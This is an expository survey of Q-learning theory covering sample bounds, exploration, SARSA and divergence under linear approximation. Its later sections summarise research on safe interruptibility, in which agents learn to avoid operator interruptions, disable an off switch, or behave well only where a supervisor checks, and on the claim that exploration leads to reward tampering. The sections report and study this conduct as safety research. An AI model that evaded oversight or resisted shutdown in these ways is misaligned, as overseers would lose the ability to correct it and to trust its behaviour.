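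Errors fade most slowly when they make all Q-values too high or too low by the same amount, but such errors don't change the greedy policy. In the Home and Away example with γ = 0.99, staying at Away has value 200, while going and staying at Home have values 198 and 197.02. The learner has to estimate values near 200, although the choice at Home depends on a difference of 0.98. Like RVI Q-learning, Devraj and Meyn's relative Q-learning subtracts a multiple of a reference value in every update. With suitable step sizes, its asymptotic variance stays bounded as γ approaches 1, whereas that of Q-learning grows as 1/(1 − γ)² even with the best step sizes.

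### How many samples Q-learning needs

An asymptotic rate does not bound the error after a given number of updates. Most finite-time results are for the synchronous algorithm, which updates every state-action pair in each iteration using simulated samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, these results give the number of samples needed to bring every entry of the Q-table within ε of Q* with high probability.

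*Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) gives the sharpest sample count. It proves that Q-learning needs on the order of H⁴/ε² samples per state-action pair, up to logarithmic factors, where H is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

| Step size | Samples per state-action pair, up to logarithmic factors | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2^H · H⁴/ε² | Even-Dar and Mansour |
| 1/n^0.8 | H⁵/ε^2.5 | Even-Dar and Mansour |
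| 1/(1 + n/H) | H⁵/ε² | Wainwright |
| 1/(1 + n/H), or constant of order ε²/H³ | H⁴/ε² | Li and colleagues |

The fourth power of H is exact for these two kinds of step size. Wainwright had already given a hard problem for which his theory predicted about H⁴/ε² iterations. Li and colleagues then constructed a problem with four states and two actions and proved that Q-learning can't solve it in fewer with any constant or rescaled step size.

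The lowest power of H that any algorithm can achieve is 3. Methods that estimate a model reach it, as do versions of Q-learning that reduce the variance of their updates. At γ = 0.99, ordinary Q-learning's extra factor of H means it needs about 100 times as many samples. If every state has only one action, the update contains no maximum, and ordinary Q-learning also needs only H³/ε² samples per state.

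These are worst cases. If we halve the rewards in Home and Away to fit the range from 0 to 1, errors must be below 0.2 for the greedy choice to be safe. The formula then gives a million samples for the four state-action pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. But nothing in Home and Away is random, so synchronous Q-learning with a step size of 1 is the same as value iteration and needs 38 sweeps, or 152 samples.

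### Constant steps

In practice, people often keep the step size constant. This removes the initial error quickly and lets the learner follow a changing problem, but the Q-table approaches only a neighbourhood of Q*.

*A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (Lee, Hu and He, 2021) gives a finite-time bound for independent samples from a fixed distribution. In this bound, each sample multiplies the initial error by 1 − α d_min(1 − γ), where d_min is the probability of the rarest pair. If the four pairs in Home and Away are equally likely and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.9975, so the initial error shrinks tenfold in about 920 samples. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) shows that the mean-squared error decays geometrically to a level proportional to α, even when the behaviour policy changes with the table.

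The factor in Lee and colleagues' bound allows for the worst pair at every step. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026) replaces it with the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that repeated multiplication by matrices from a set can produce. Each matrix in the set describes how an update changes the error under one greedy policy. Since the greedy policy changes during learning, the matrices can occur in many orders.

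The table keeps changing inside the neighbourhood. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) proves that the table's distribution converges, and that the mean of this distribution generally differs from Q*. Under conditions that exclude exact ties between actions, the difference is αB plus terms of order α² up to logarithmic factors, where B doesn't depend on α. Earlier results implied only an upper bound of order √α on this difference.

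Averaging the table over time removes the fluctuations but leaves this bias. Running the algorithm with step sizes α and 2α and combining the two averages removes most of it. Their biases are about αB and 2αB, so twice the first average minus the second has a bias of only order α².

To reach a chosen accuracy ε, the learner can fix a small enough step size in advance. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) proves that one continuous run with such a step needs on the order of H⁴/(μ_min ε²) transitions, where μ_min is the long-run share of the rarest state-action pair, plus a term for the time the process takes to reach different pairs. The final table is within ε of Q* with high probability, without averaging. The step size in the theorem is ε²/(4096H³L), where L is a logarithm larger than 1. For H = 10 and ε = 0.2 this is below 10⁻⁸, so the theorem is useful for deciding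 how to scale the step size but not for choosing its actual value.

Another option is to start with large steps and end with small ones. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* (Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu, 2026) studies a schedule in which the step size falls linearly from η to zero over a number of updates that the learner must choose in advance. In the one-state problem, a run that starts at η = ½ cuts the initial error tenfold in 92 updates, and the small steps at the end average out much of the noise.

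### Overestimation

Noise also has a systematic effect on Q-learning, because the update takes a maximum and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Take the one-state problem again, but with two actions that each pay 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have the true value 10. Suppose the learner updates both entries in each iteration with a constant step size. Let m be the long-run average of each entry, and let d be the average amount by which the larger entry exceeds the mean of the two. The average target is 1 + 0.9(m + d), and it must equal m, so

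m = 10 + 9d.

With α = 0.1, d is about 0.13 and the entries average about 11.2. With α = 0.01, they average about 10.4. Each update feeds the excess back into the next target, and over many updates this multiplies it by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99.

Overestimating every action value by the same amount would not change the greedy policy, but noise is rarely equal across states. Suppose that in another state the agent can either take a certain reward of 9.5 and end the episode, or earn nothing now and enter the noisy state. Entering is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. With α = 0.1, the learner values entering at about 0.9 × 11.3 = 10.2 on average, so it chooses the worse option.

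This overestimation is consistent with the convergence proof. A single target is an unbiased sample of the Bellman update of the current table, but if the table is noisy, its Bellman update is too high on average. Under the Robbins-Monro conditions, the noise in the table goes to zero, so d does too, and the overestimation disappears in the limit, though some of it can remain at any finite time.

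Overestimation also roughly explains the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) in the sample count. With one action and noise of variance 1, the typical error is about √(α/(2(1 − γ))), so an accuracy of ε allows a step size of order (1 − γ)ε². With two tied actions, the overestimate is of order √α/(1 − γ), and the step size must fall to order (1 − γ)²ε². Since removing the initial error takes time proportional to 1/(α(1 − γ)), taking the maximum multiplies the sample count by an extra 1/(1 − γ), the difference between the third and fourth powers. Li and colleagues' lower bound makes this effect of overestimation rigorous.

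Their analysis uses an asymmetry between the lower and upper bounds on the error of the maximum in any next state. The lower bound is the error of the truly best action's entry, so it always follows the same optimal policy. The upper bound is the error of the entry that is currently highest, so it switches when a different entry becomes highest. Lee and colleagues use the same fact to bound the error between two simpler processes. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (2026) derives separate bounds for overestimates and underestimates. These bounds differ until the errors reach the level of the noise.

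Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two tables, A and B. Each update picks one of them, for example by a coin toss. To update A, the learner finds the action that looks best in A and uses B's value for that action in the target:

A(s,a) ← A(s,a) + α [ r + γ B(s′,a*) − A(s,a) ], where a* is the best action in s′ according to A.

Updates of B swap the roles of A and B. In the example with two tied actions, the difference between the two actions' entries in A is independent of the difference in B. An action whose entry is too high in A is no more likely to have a high entry in B, so the entries average exactly 10.

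Double Q-learning can underestimate values instead. If one action is worth 1 more than another and A picks the worse one a tenth of the time, an accurate B gives an estimate that is 0.1 too low on average. Van Hasselt showed that the algorithm still converges to the optimal policy and performs well on some problems where overestimation makes Q-learning do poorly. Xiong and colleagues proved finite-time bounds for it in 2020, but Li and colleagues considered it unclear whether it provably needs fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning.

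## What does visiting every state and action infinitely often demand?

To visit every state and action infinitely often, an agent must keep trying actions that look inferior, and it must always be able to return to every state. Exploration reduces the reward the agent collects while it learns. After an irreversible step, the agent can't return to some states unless someone resets it.

### A learner that never explores

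Suppose a Q-learning agent in Home and Away starts from a table of zeros, always takes the action with the highest entry, and breaks the first tie by staying Home. The reward of 1 raises the entry for staying above zero, while the entry for going remains 0, so the agent stays at every later step. Each target is 1 plus 0.9 times the entry for staying, so that entry settles at 10 instead of its true value of 17.2. No choice of step sizes can correct this, because the agent never updates the other three entries.

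A greedy learner can still end up acting optimally. If every entry starts at 20, the largest possible return in this problem, no entry can be lower than the action's true value. Staying Home lowers that action's entry below 20, so the agent tries going to Away. There, the entry for returning also falls below 20 but the entry for staying does not, so the agent soon stays for good. This is optimal, although the entry for staying Home is still too high. The method needs an upper bound on the return, and if rewards are random, a few bad samples can still make the agent abandon the best action forever.

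Singh and colleagues point out that greedy learners had produced the world's best backgammon program and strong elevator controllers. The dice help in backgammon because they lead to many different positions even if the program never explores.

### Exploring less and less

The usual remedy is to explore with a probability that fades but never reaches zero. Singh and colleagues call a policy GLIE, short for greedy in the limit with infinite exploration, if

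1. the agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and
2. in the limit, it takes the action with the highest table entry with probability 1.

For example, an ε-greedy agent can explore with probability c/n on its n-th visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. This probability goes to zero, so the agent becomes greedy in the limit. With m actions, each action has a probability of at least c/(mn) on the n-th visit. These probabilities add up to infinity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

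If the probabilities of trying an action sum to infinity, the action is guaranteed to be tried infinitely often. For independent events, this is the Borel-Cantelli lemma. An agent's choices aren't independent, because each one changes the table that guides the next, so Singh and colleagues use an extended version of the lemma in which each probability is conditional on the past.

The agent must also keep visiting every state. This follows if the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, and if the agent takes every action infinitely often in each state it visits infinitely often. Suppose the agent visited only some of the states infinitely often. One of these states would have an action that leads out of the group with positive probability. The agent would take this action infinitely often, so it would also leave the group infinitely often. Since there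 are only finitely many states outside, it would visit one of them infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

The guarantee can hold even with very little exploration. The table shows how often, on average, an agent with two actions tries the one that looks worse.

| Exploration probability on the n-th visit | Expected tries in a million visits | GLIE? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/n² | 0.4 | No, the tries run out |
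| 0.5/n | 3.6 | Yes |
| 0.5/√n | 500 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | No, the agent never becomes greedy |

With the schedule 0.5/n, a hundred tries would take about 10¹⁷³ visits. If the agent in Home and Away uses this schedule and starts out preferring to stay, it has a 2.6% chance of never leaving Home in its first million steps.

Boltzmann exploration, another common rule, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so actions with nearly equal entries get nearly equal chances. Singh and colleagues make it GLIE by setting β to ln n divided by the gap between the highest and lowest entries in the state. With two actions, the lower-valued one then has probability 1/(n + 1).

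If a Q-learning agent follows a GLIE policy in a communicating MDP, its table converges to Q* and its behaviour becomes optimal. The coin-tossing agent's table also converges to Q*, but its behaviour does not become optimal.

### SARSA and the cost of one's own mistakes

Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of the greedy policy, whatever policy the agent follows. SARSA is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent follows. Its name lists the data for one update: state, action, reward, next state, next action.

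Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here a′ is the action that the agent takes next. Q-learning would use the highest entry in s′ instead.

The difference matters whenever the agent explores. If two learners in Home and Away both choose every action by tossing a coin, their tables converge to different values.

| State | Action | Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay | 17.2 | 7.525 |
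| Home | go | 18 | 6.975 |
| Away | stay | 20 | 8.975 |
| Away | return | 16.2 | 6.525 |

SARSA's table is correct for an agent that keeps tossing coins. Going Away gives up a reward of 1 now, and that agent gains too little from being there because the next toss may send it back Home. But the table ranks the actions at Home in the wrong order for an agent that stops tossing coins.

SARSA therefore needs the second GLIE condition to reach Q*, whereas Q-learning needs only infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. As exploration fades, SARSA's targets approach those of Q-learning, and Singh and colleagues' lemma still applies because the remaining bias shrinks to zero.

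With constant exploration, SARSA's result depends on ε. If an agent in Home and Away goes when Home and stays when Away, except when it explores, being Away is worth 2 − 1.5ε more than being Home. Going from Home is better than staying there only if 0.9 times this difference exceeds 1, so SARSA's preferred action at Home changes when ε is about 0.59.

Singh and colleagues give a deterministic example with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. For an agent that never explores, going right from one state is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. Going right leads to a state with a penalized action, which this agent can avoid. If half of all actions are exploratory, the agent sometimes takes the penalized action. Going left is then worth 58.8 and going right 58.6, so the best action changes from right to left.

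They also prove that SARSA finds the best policy available to an agent that must keep exploring. The proof covers any rule that gives each action a fixed probability based on its rank, including ε-greedy exploration with a constant ε. SARSA's table then converges, and ranking the actions by its entries gives the best policy of this kind. Q-learning does not find this policy in general. As the paper acknowledges, SARSA's step sizes must shrink to zero, so in the limit the agent awkwardly keeps exploring without learning anything from it.

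### How exploration affects speed

GLIE gives no bound on how long learning takes. The finite-time bound by Nanda and Chen shows how the learning time depends on exploration. Their agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise uses a softmax rule such as Boltzmann exploration, whose temperature τ controls how strongly it favours actions with high Q-values. The parameters ε and τ and the step size α are constant.

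They assume only that some policy, which the agent need never follow, makes the process irreducible over the states. In a finite MDP, this is equivalent to the MDP being communicating, because an agent that gives every action a positive probability will eventually take any route that exists. Earlier analyses of this kind required every policy used during learning to reach all states at some minimum rate.

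In their bound, each step multiplies the contribution of the initial squared error by 1 − αc₁, where

c₁ = ½ (ε/m)^r μ δ (1 − γ).

Here m is the number of actions. The other constants describe one fixed policy that makes the process irreducible. The constant μ is the long-run fraction of time that the process spends in its least-visited state under that policy. The constant δ is a lower bound on the probability that the lazy version of the process, which stays put with probability 1/2 at each step, is in any given state r steps after starting from any other.

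In Home and Away, taking the coin-tossing policy as the fixed policy gives μ = ½, r = 1 and δ = ¼, so c₁ is ε/320. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, this contribution shrinks tenfold in about 74,000 steps. Problems with long routes are much worse because r is an exponent. With r = 20 and two actions, the factor (ε/m)^r is about 10⁻²⁶ at the same ε.

Less exploration slows down learning but improves the agent's behaviour for a given table. Nanda and Chen measure behaviour by how far the Q-values of the agent's current policy are from Q*. Their bound on the expected square of this gap is

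12γ²/(1 − γ)² · (expected squared error of the table) + 12ε²/(1 − γ)⁴ + a term proportional to τ².

Lowering ε shrinks the second term but makes the first fall more slowly. Because ε is constant, the second term never disappears. With ε = 1, the agent explores on every step and learns fastest, but it never uses what it has learned.

The trade-off is real, but the bound is too loose to help choose ε. The analysis assumes rewards of at most 1 in size, so with γ = 0.9 all returns lie between −10 and 10 and can differ by at most 20. At ε = 0.1, the second term alone allows a gap of about 35. In Home and Away, the ε-greedy agent with a perfect table loses only about a tenth of its return at that ε.

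### States with no way back

Nanda and Chen also prove that their assumption cannot be dropped. Their counterexample is a process with one action in each state, a reward of 1 everywhere and γ = 0, so every true value is 1. State X leads to Y, and Y leads only to itself. A learner that starts in Y never visits X, so if the entry for X starts at 0, it stays at 0 whatever the step sizes are.

The proof covers the whole table in a single continuous run. An agent that can never return to a state doesn't need the right entries for it, but errors in those entries matter if someone uses the table elsewhere. Consider a variant of Home and Away without the return action, where the agent can go Away at most once. If its table starts at zeros, the entries for Away are still 0 when it goes, so the entry for going stays at 0. The agent then learns that staying Away is worth 20, but it can't update the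 entry for going again. If a designer copies the table into a new agent at Home, the new agent stays there and earns 10 instead of 18.

If the designer keeps resetting the learner to Home, the learner can keep trying each action there, and the standard theorem applies.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, study when resetting the agent after each episode is enough to ensure infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. Their agent tries to maximise the undiscounted probability of reaching a target state. Each episode starts at a fixed initial state and ends when the agent reaches a target or another terminal state. They assume that the non-terminal states contain no region in which the agent could stay forever. Every episode then ends with probability 1, and an ε-greedy agent tries every pair infinitely often, provided that every state is reachable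 from the start. Otherwise, the agent could enter such a region and never finish the episode, so it would visit the pairs outside the region only finitely often.

Under this assumption, Chang and Bansal prove that Q-learning converges to the correct probabilities. Their proof uses the worst-case expected time to termination in place of the discount factor. Merging all terminal states and giving a reward of 1 for entering a target turns this into an undiscounted problem in which every policy terminates. Tsitsiklis seems to have covered that case in 1994, although Chang and Bansal describe their problem as distinct from stochastic shortest paths because there may be no policy that reaches a target with certainty.

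If a problem has regions where the agent could stay forever, a standard procedure first collapses each region into a single state. Chang and Bansal did this for three of their nine test problems. The procedure requires knowing which transitions are possible, which a learner in an unknown environment may not know.

Their experiments also show that visiting every state and action infinitely often guarantees little in practice. In one problem the target was at least 76 steps from the start. Ordinary Q-learning with step size 1/n still estimated the probability of success as 0 after 280 million samples, although every episode reached the target and the true probability was 1. A version that stored each episode and made its updates in reverse order found the correct probability within 215 samples. In the usual order, the first pass copies zeros from one entry to the next, and later corrections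 move back only about one state per episode. Reverse order carries the target's value back to the start in a single sweep.

### Trying everything in an unknown world

Designers cannot always provide resets. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that without them, and under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to eventually become optimal in any computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

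The danger exists even in a finite problem with GLIE exploration. Suppose Home has a third action, jumping, which ends the agent's run for good. If the agent explores with probability 0.5/n on its n-th visit to Home and jumps only when it explores, it has about a 9% chance of surviving a million visits. If it kept returning to Home forever, it would eventually jump with probability 1.

Cohen and colleagues consider a much more general setting, in which the agent may remember its whole history and the environment may have infinitely many states. They require only that a computer program can calculate the environment's probabilities. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still achievable from its current position, with probability 1. An agent caught in a trap meets this standard, since no policy could do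 better from there.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any event E. They call E accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and following a fixed plan from there for some number of steps would cause E with at least some fixed positive probability. The theorem states that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause E or reach a point after which E is no longer accessible. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they call incapacitated.

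The proof shows that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose the agent follows some plan only finitely many times, although the situation in which it could do so keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent follows the plan one more time, and from then on pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never follows the plan again, so it would have the same experiences in both environments.
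4. In the second environment, it would keep passing up the maximum reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the assumption.

The agent therefore follows every such plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer rewards close to the maximum forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. They say the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. For agents that are optimal only on average over time, they prove a slightly weaker version, in which E happens or stops being regularly accessible.

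The theorem applies to agents with a guarantee for all computable environments, however strange. An agent can be capable without that guarantee, so the theorem does not show that capable agents in general will destroy themselves. AIXI, an idealised agent that always maximises its expected reward given its beliefs, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In one example, an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of ½, or test another action that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. If a test at step 100 fails, the agent believes with probability 102/103 that the second action will never give a reward. It then stops testing because the possible gain from another test no longer makes up for the reward it would lose by skipping the safe action.

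The theorem also gives no time limit, and its definition of "incapacitated" includes an agent whose operators have removed every means of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues argue that for an advanced agent in the real world this would be a huge loss of ability, since people can harm themselves even with a pen. That is a judgement about the world, and the theorem doesn't depend on it. Like the theorem, the claim that exploration must lead an agent to tamper with its own reward signal assumes that the agent tries everything.

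As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to gain more information. Because it starts with limited uncertainty, it can gain only a limited amount of information, so the probability that it defers goes to zero. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor.

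One experiment tested Mentee, an agent that sometimes defers to a mentor, in a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, while deferring on about 7% of steps. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor. The rest of its behaviour has no safety guarantee, because it could generalise badly and walk into a trap while pursuing reward.

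### Interrupted learners

A human who stops an agent before it does something dangerous also changes what the agent experiences. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked whether a learner would learn to avoid such interruptions. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it may learn to stay inside.

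"Safely Interruptible Agents" models an interruption as a temporary change of policy, during which the agent follows a rule chosen by its designers. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the one that would be optimal if no further interruptions occurred.

In Home and Away, suppose an operator makes the agent return whenever it is Away. Q-learning still values going at 18, so it keeps going, although the operator sends it back each time and its average reward falls to zero. SARSA's targets include the forced action, so it values going at about 8.1 and staying Home at about 10, and it stays Home, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning earns less than SARSA but does not learn to avoid the operator.

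Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite communicating MDPs with bounded rewards and the usual step sizes, provided the agent keeps exploring despite interruptions. If the operator always succeeded, the agent would never stay Away, and starting from a table of zeros it would never learn that staying there gives a reward of 2. Each interruption must therefore fail with some probability, which can shrink to zero. For example, on the n-th visit to a state, the agent can explore with probability c/√n and an interruption can fail with probability c′/√n. The product cc′/n sums to infinity, so every action still occurs infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong also show that a simple change makes SARSA safely interruptible.

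*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any process that changes the agent's actions, including safety filters and damaged motors. The change may depend on the agent's whole policy. Q-learning still converges to the Q* of the unmodified problem if every state-action pair occurs infinitely often. But ε-greedy exploration no longer ensures this, since a filter may block some actions.

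SARSA has two versions in this setting. Virtual Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, and it converges to the same Q* as Q-learning under GLIE conditions. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was carried out, so it accounts for later modifications but ignores any change to the current action. The equations for its limit may have no solution, and the convergence proof covers only problems where a solution exists. Both versions are on-policy, so whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy is not enough to predict how it responds to interruptions.

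An experiment with a supervisor shows the differences. An agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Doing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Whenever the agent is in reality, the supervisor checks how the agent's policy would behave in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the episode and the agent receives a penalty of 3. Langlois and Everitt also tested evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward. For each algorithm, all 100 runs settled on the same policy.

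| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest policy that always does the task and chooses reality would average 1.8. Evolution strategies got the highest reward by finding a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor can easily see that they exploit the flaw.

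Ignoring modifications can also be harmful. In a small grid world, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned not to. In another grid world, which had an off switch, agents trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, and the others left it alone.

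Whether Q-learning learns to avoid interruptions depends on which action the designer records. Suppose the agent in Home and Away tries to stay Away and the operator sends it back. If the designer records the action carried out, returning, the Q-table entry for staying doesn't change. If the designer records the action the agent chose, staying Away appears to give no reward and lead Home, so Q-learning learns to avoid the interruption by staying Home.

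## What is lost when the table is replaced by a neural network?

Replacing the table with a neural network removes the guarantee that Q-learning converges to Q*. Even with a much simpler approximation, a weighted sum of fixed features, the learned values can grow without limit. The most general recent results show only that suitable exploration keeps these values bounded.

### A finite problem can be too large for a table

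The convergence theorem assumes that the problem is finite and that the learner stores its values in a table. These are separate assumptions, because a finite problem can still be far too large for a table.

The state of an agent that reads and writes text is the text so far, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). If there are 50,000 possible tokens and the agent can read 1,000 at a time, which is modest for current systems, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full-length texts. An agent that met a billion new states every second for a billion years would meet about 3 × 10²⁵ of them, fewer than the number of possible six-token texts. Most full-length texts are nonsense, but even if only two continuations made sense at each token, there would still be about 10³⁰¹ sensible ones.

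The condition of infinitely many visits can still be met in principle, since an agent that is restarted forever and gives every token a positive probability would visit every text infinitely often. In any feasible run, though, almost every long text the agent meets is new. A table's entry for a new state is the initial value the designer chose, so the condition is no use for analysing such a run. The agent must generalise, which means using what it learned in some states to estimate the values of others.

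Linear approximation is the simplest way to do this. The designer describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers, its features φ(s,a), and the learner keeps one weight for each feature. The estimate of Q(s,a) is the weighted sum φ(s,a)·w, and the Q-learning update becomes

w ← w + α [ r + γ max_a′ φ(s′,a′)·w − φ(s,a)·w ] φ(s,a).

The bracket is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and each weight changes in proportion to its feature. Tabular Q-learning is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature. A neural network also learns the features, which makes it harder to analyse, but the linear case is enough to show what can go wrong.

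### Two states that share one weight

Suppose state A has the feature 1 and state B has the feature 2, so a single weight w gives them the estimated values w and 2w. Each state has one action. A leads to B, B leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. Both true values are therefore 0, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and suppose the learner updates only from A. The new evidence is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w and the old estimate is w, so

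w ← w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w.

After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times as large as at the start. In a table, the entry for A would move toward 0.9 times the entry for B and stop there. Here, raising A's value raises B's value by twice as much, so the target, 0.9 times B's value, rises faster than A's value does.

Smaller steps don't prevent divergence in this example. An update with step size α multiplies w by 1 + 0.8α, and the product of these factors is infinite if the step sizes sum to infinity. The tabular theorem requires that they do, so meeting this condition guarantees that w diverges unless it starts at 0.

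Updates from B shrink w. The gap there is 1.8w − 2w = −0.2w, and B's feature doubles the step, so each update multiplies w by 0.96. With two updates from B for every update from A, w shrinks overall, but with equal numbers of each it grows. An agent that followed the process would enter B and stay there, so its updates would drive w to zero.

### Why the contraction argument fails

In the tabular proof, a Bellman update shrinks the largest error by the factor γ. When a learner has shared weights, usually no choice of weights produces the updated table. The learner instead projects that table onto the closest one it can represent, measured by average squared difference over the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that convergence requires the update and the projection together to be a contraction.

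In the example with w = 1 and equal amounts of data from A and B, they are not.

| | A | B | Largest error | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting table | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.24 |
| After the Bellman update | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.55 |
| Closest representable table | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.41 |

The true values are 0, so the entries are also the errors. The Bellman update reduces the largest error, but the projection then raises it above its starting value. The projection does reduce the squared error, but the Bellman update increases it. Under any measure of distance, at least one of the two operations must increase the error, because together they increase w by 8% per round.

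*Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) proves that applying the Bellman update several times before projecting can restore the contraction. A high enough power of γ more than offsets any expansion the projection causes. In the example, two updates are enough. They bring both values to 1.62, and the projection then gives w = 0.972.

One measure also suits both operations when the learner only estimates the values of a fixed policy, using that policy's own experience, and weights each state by its long-run share of visits. The next state then has the same distribution as the current one, so looking one step ahead can't increase the average squared error, and discounting reduces it. The projection uses the same weights, so it can't increase the error either. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used this argument in 1997 to prove that linear temporal-difference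 (TD) learning converges. TD learning replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with the value of the next state under the policy. Zhang verified this theorem in Lean too. By Pythagoras's theorem, the limit's average error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error that any choice of the linear function's weights could achieve, or about 2.3 times at γ = 0.9.

### Baird's counterexample

Divergence can occur even when there are more weights than states, as in an example Leemon Baird published in 1995. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook has seven states, eight weights, rewards of 0 and γ = 0.99. The estimated value of state i is 2wᵢ + w₈ for states 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₈ for state 7. The learner estimates the values of a policy that always moves to state 7, but its data come from a different policy that visits all seven states equally often.

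Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, so state 7 has the value 12 and the other states have the value 3. The update target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The updates for states 1 to 6 therefore all increase the shared weight w₈, while the update for state 7, whose value is only 0.12 above its target, decreases it slightly. Updating each state once from these values with α = 0.01 raises the value of state 7 from 12 to 13.06, although its true value is 0. If the sweeps continue, the weights grow about tenfold every 140 sweeps.

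Such examples combine approximation, off-policy data and bootstrapping, which means computing targets from the learner's own estimates. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three fixes the example with A and B. A table would converge. Without bootstrapping, the target for A would be the observed return of 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9. With on-policy data, the learner would mostly update from B. Q-learning is off-policy and bootstraps, so with approximation it has all three.

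The triad makes divergence possible but not certain. Deep Q-networks, which combine all three elements, learned to play many Atari games well in 2015.

### The equation may have no solution

If linear Q-learning converges, its limit solves the projected Bellman equation, meaning that applying the Bellman update and then the projection leaves the table unchanged. This equation may have no solution, or several.

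To see this, give state B a second action, stopping, with a fixed value of 0, and let the step from A to B pay a reward r. If the learner updates only from A, a solution must satisfy

w = r + 0.9 max(2w, 0).

With r = 1, the equation has no solution, because the right side is 1 for negative w and larger than w otherwise, so the learner raises w forever. With r = −1, the equation has two solutions, −1 and 1.25. A learner that starts below 1.25 settles at −1, and one that starts above it diverges. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, prove that with one weight and a fixed training policy, the equation can have one solution, two or none.

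Several papers prove convergence under conditions that rule out such cases. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gives early conditions for a fixed behaviour policy. For every choice of weights, the average squared value of the actions in the data must exceed γ² times that of the greedy actions, which usually means that the behaviour policy is already close to optimal. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) requires each weight's self-correction to outweigh the influence of all the other weights. This condition covers the tabular case and guarantees a unique solution that Q-learning reaches, but the paper also gives an example in which that solution leads to a suboptimal policy. A large enough penalty on the size of the weights can also enforce this condition, although the limit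 may then differ from Q*, as *Regularized Q-learning* (2022) points out.

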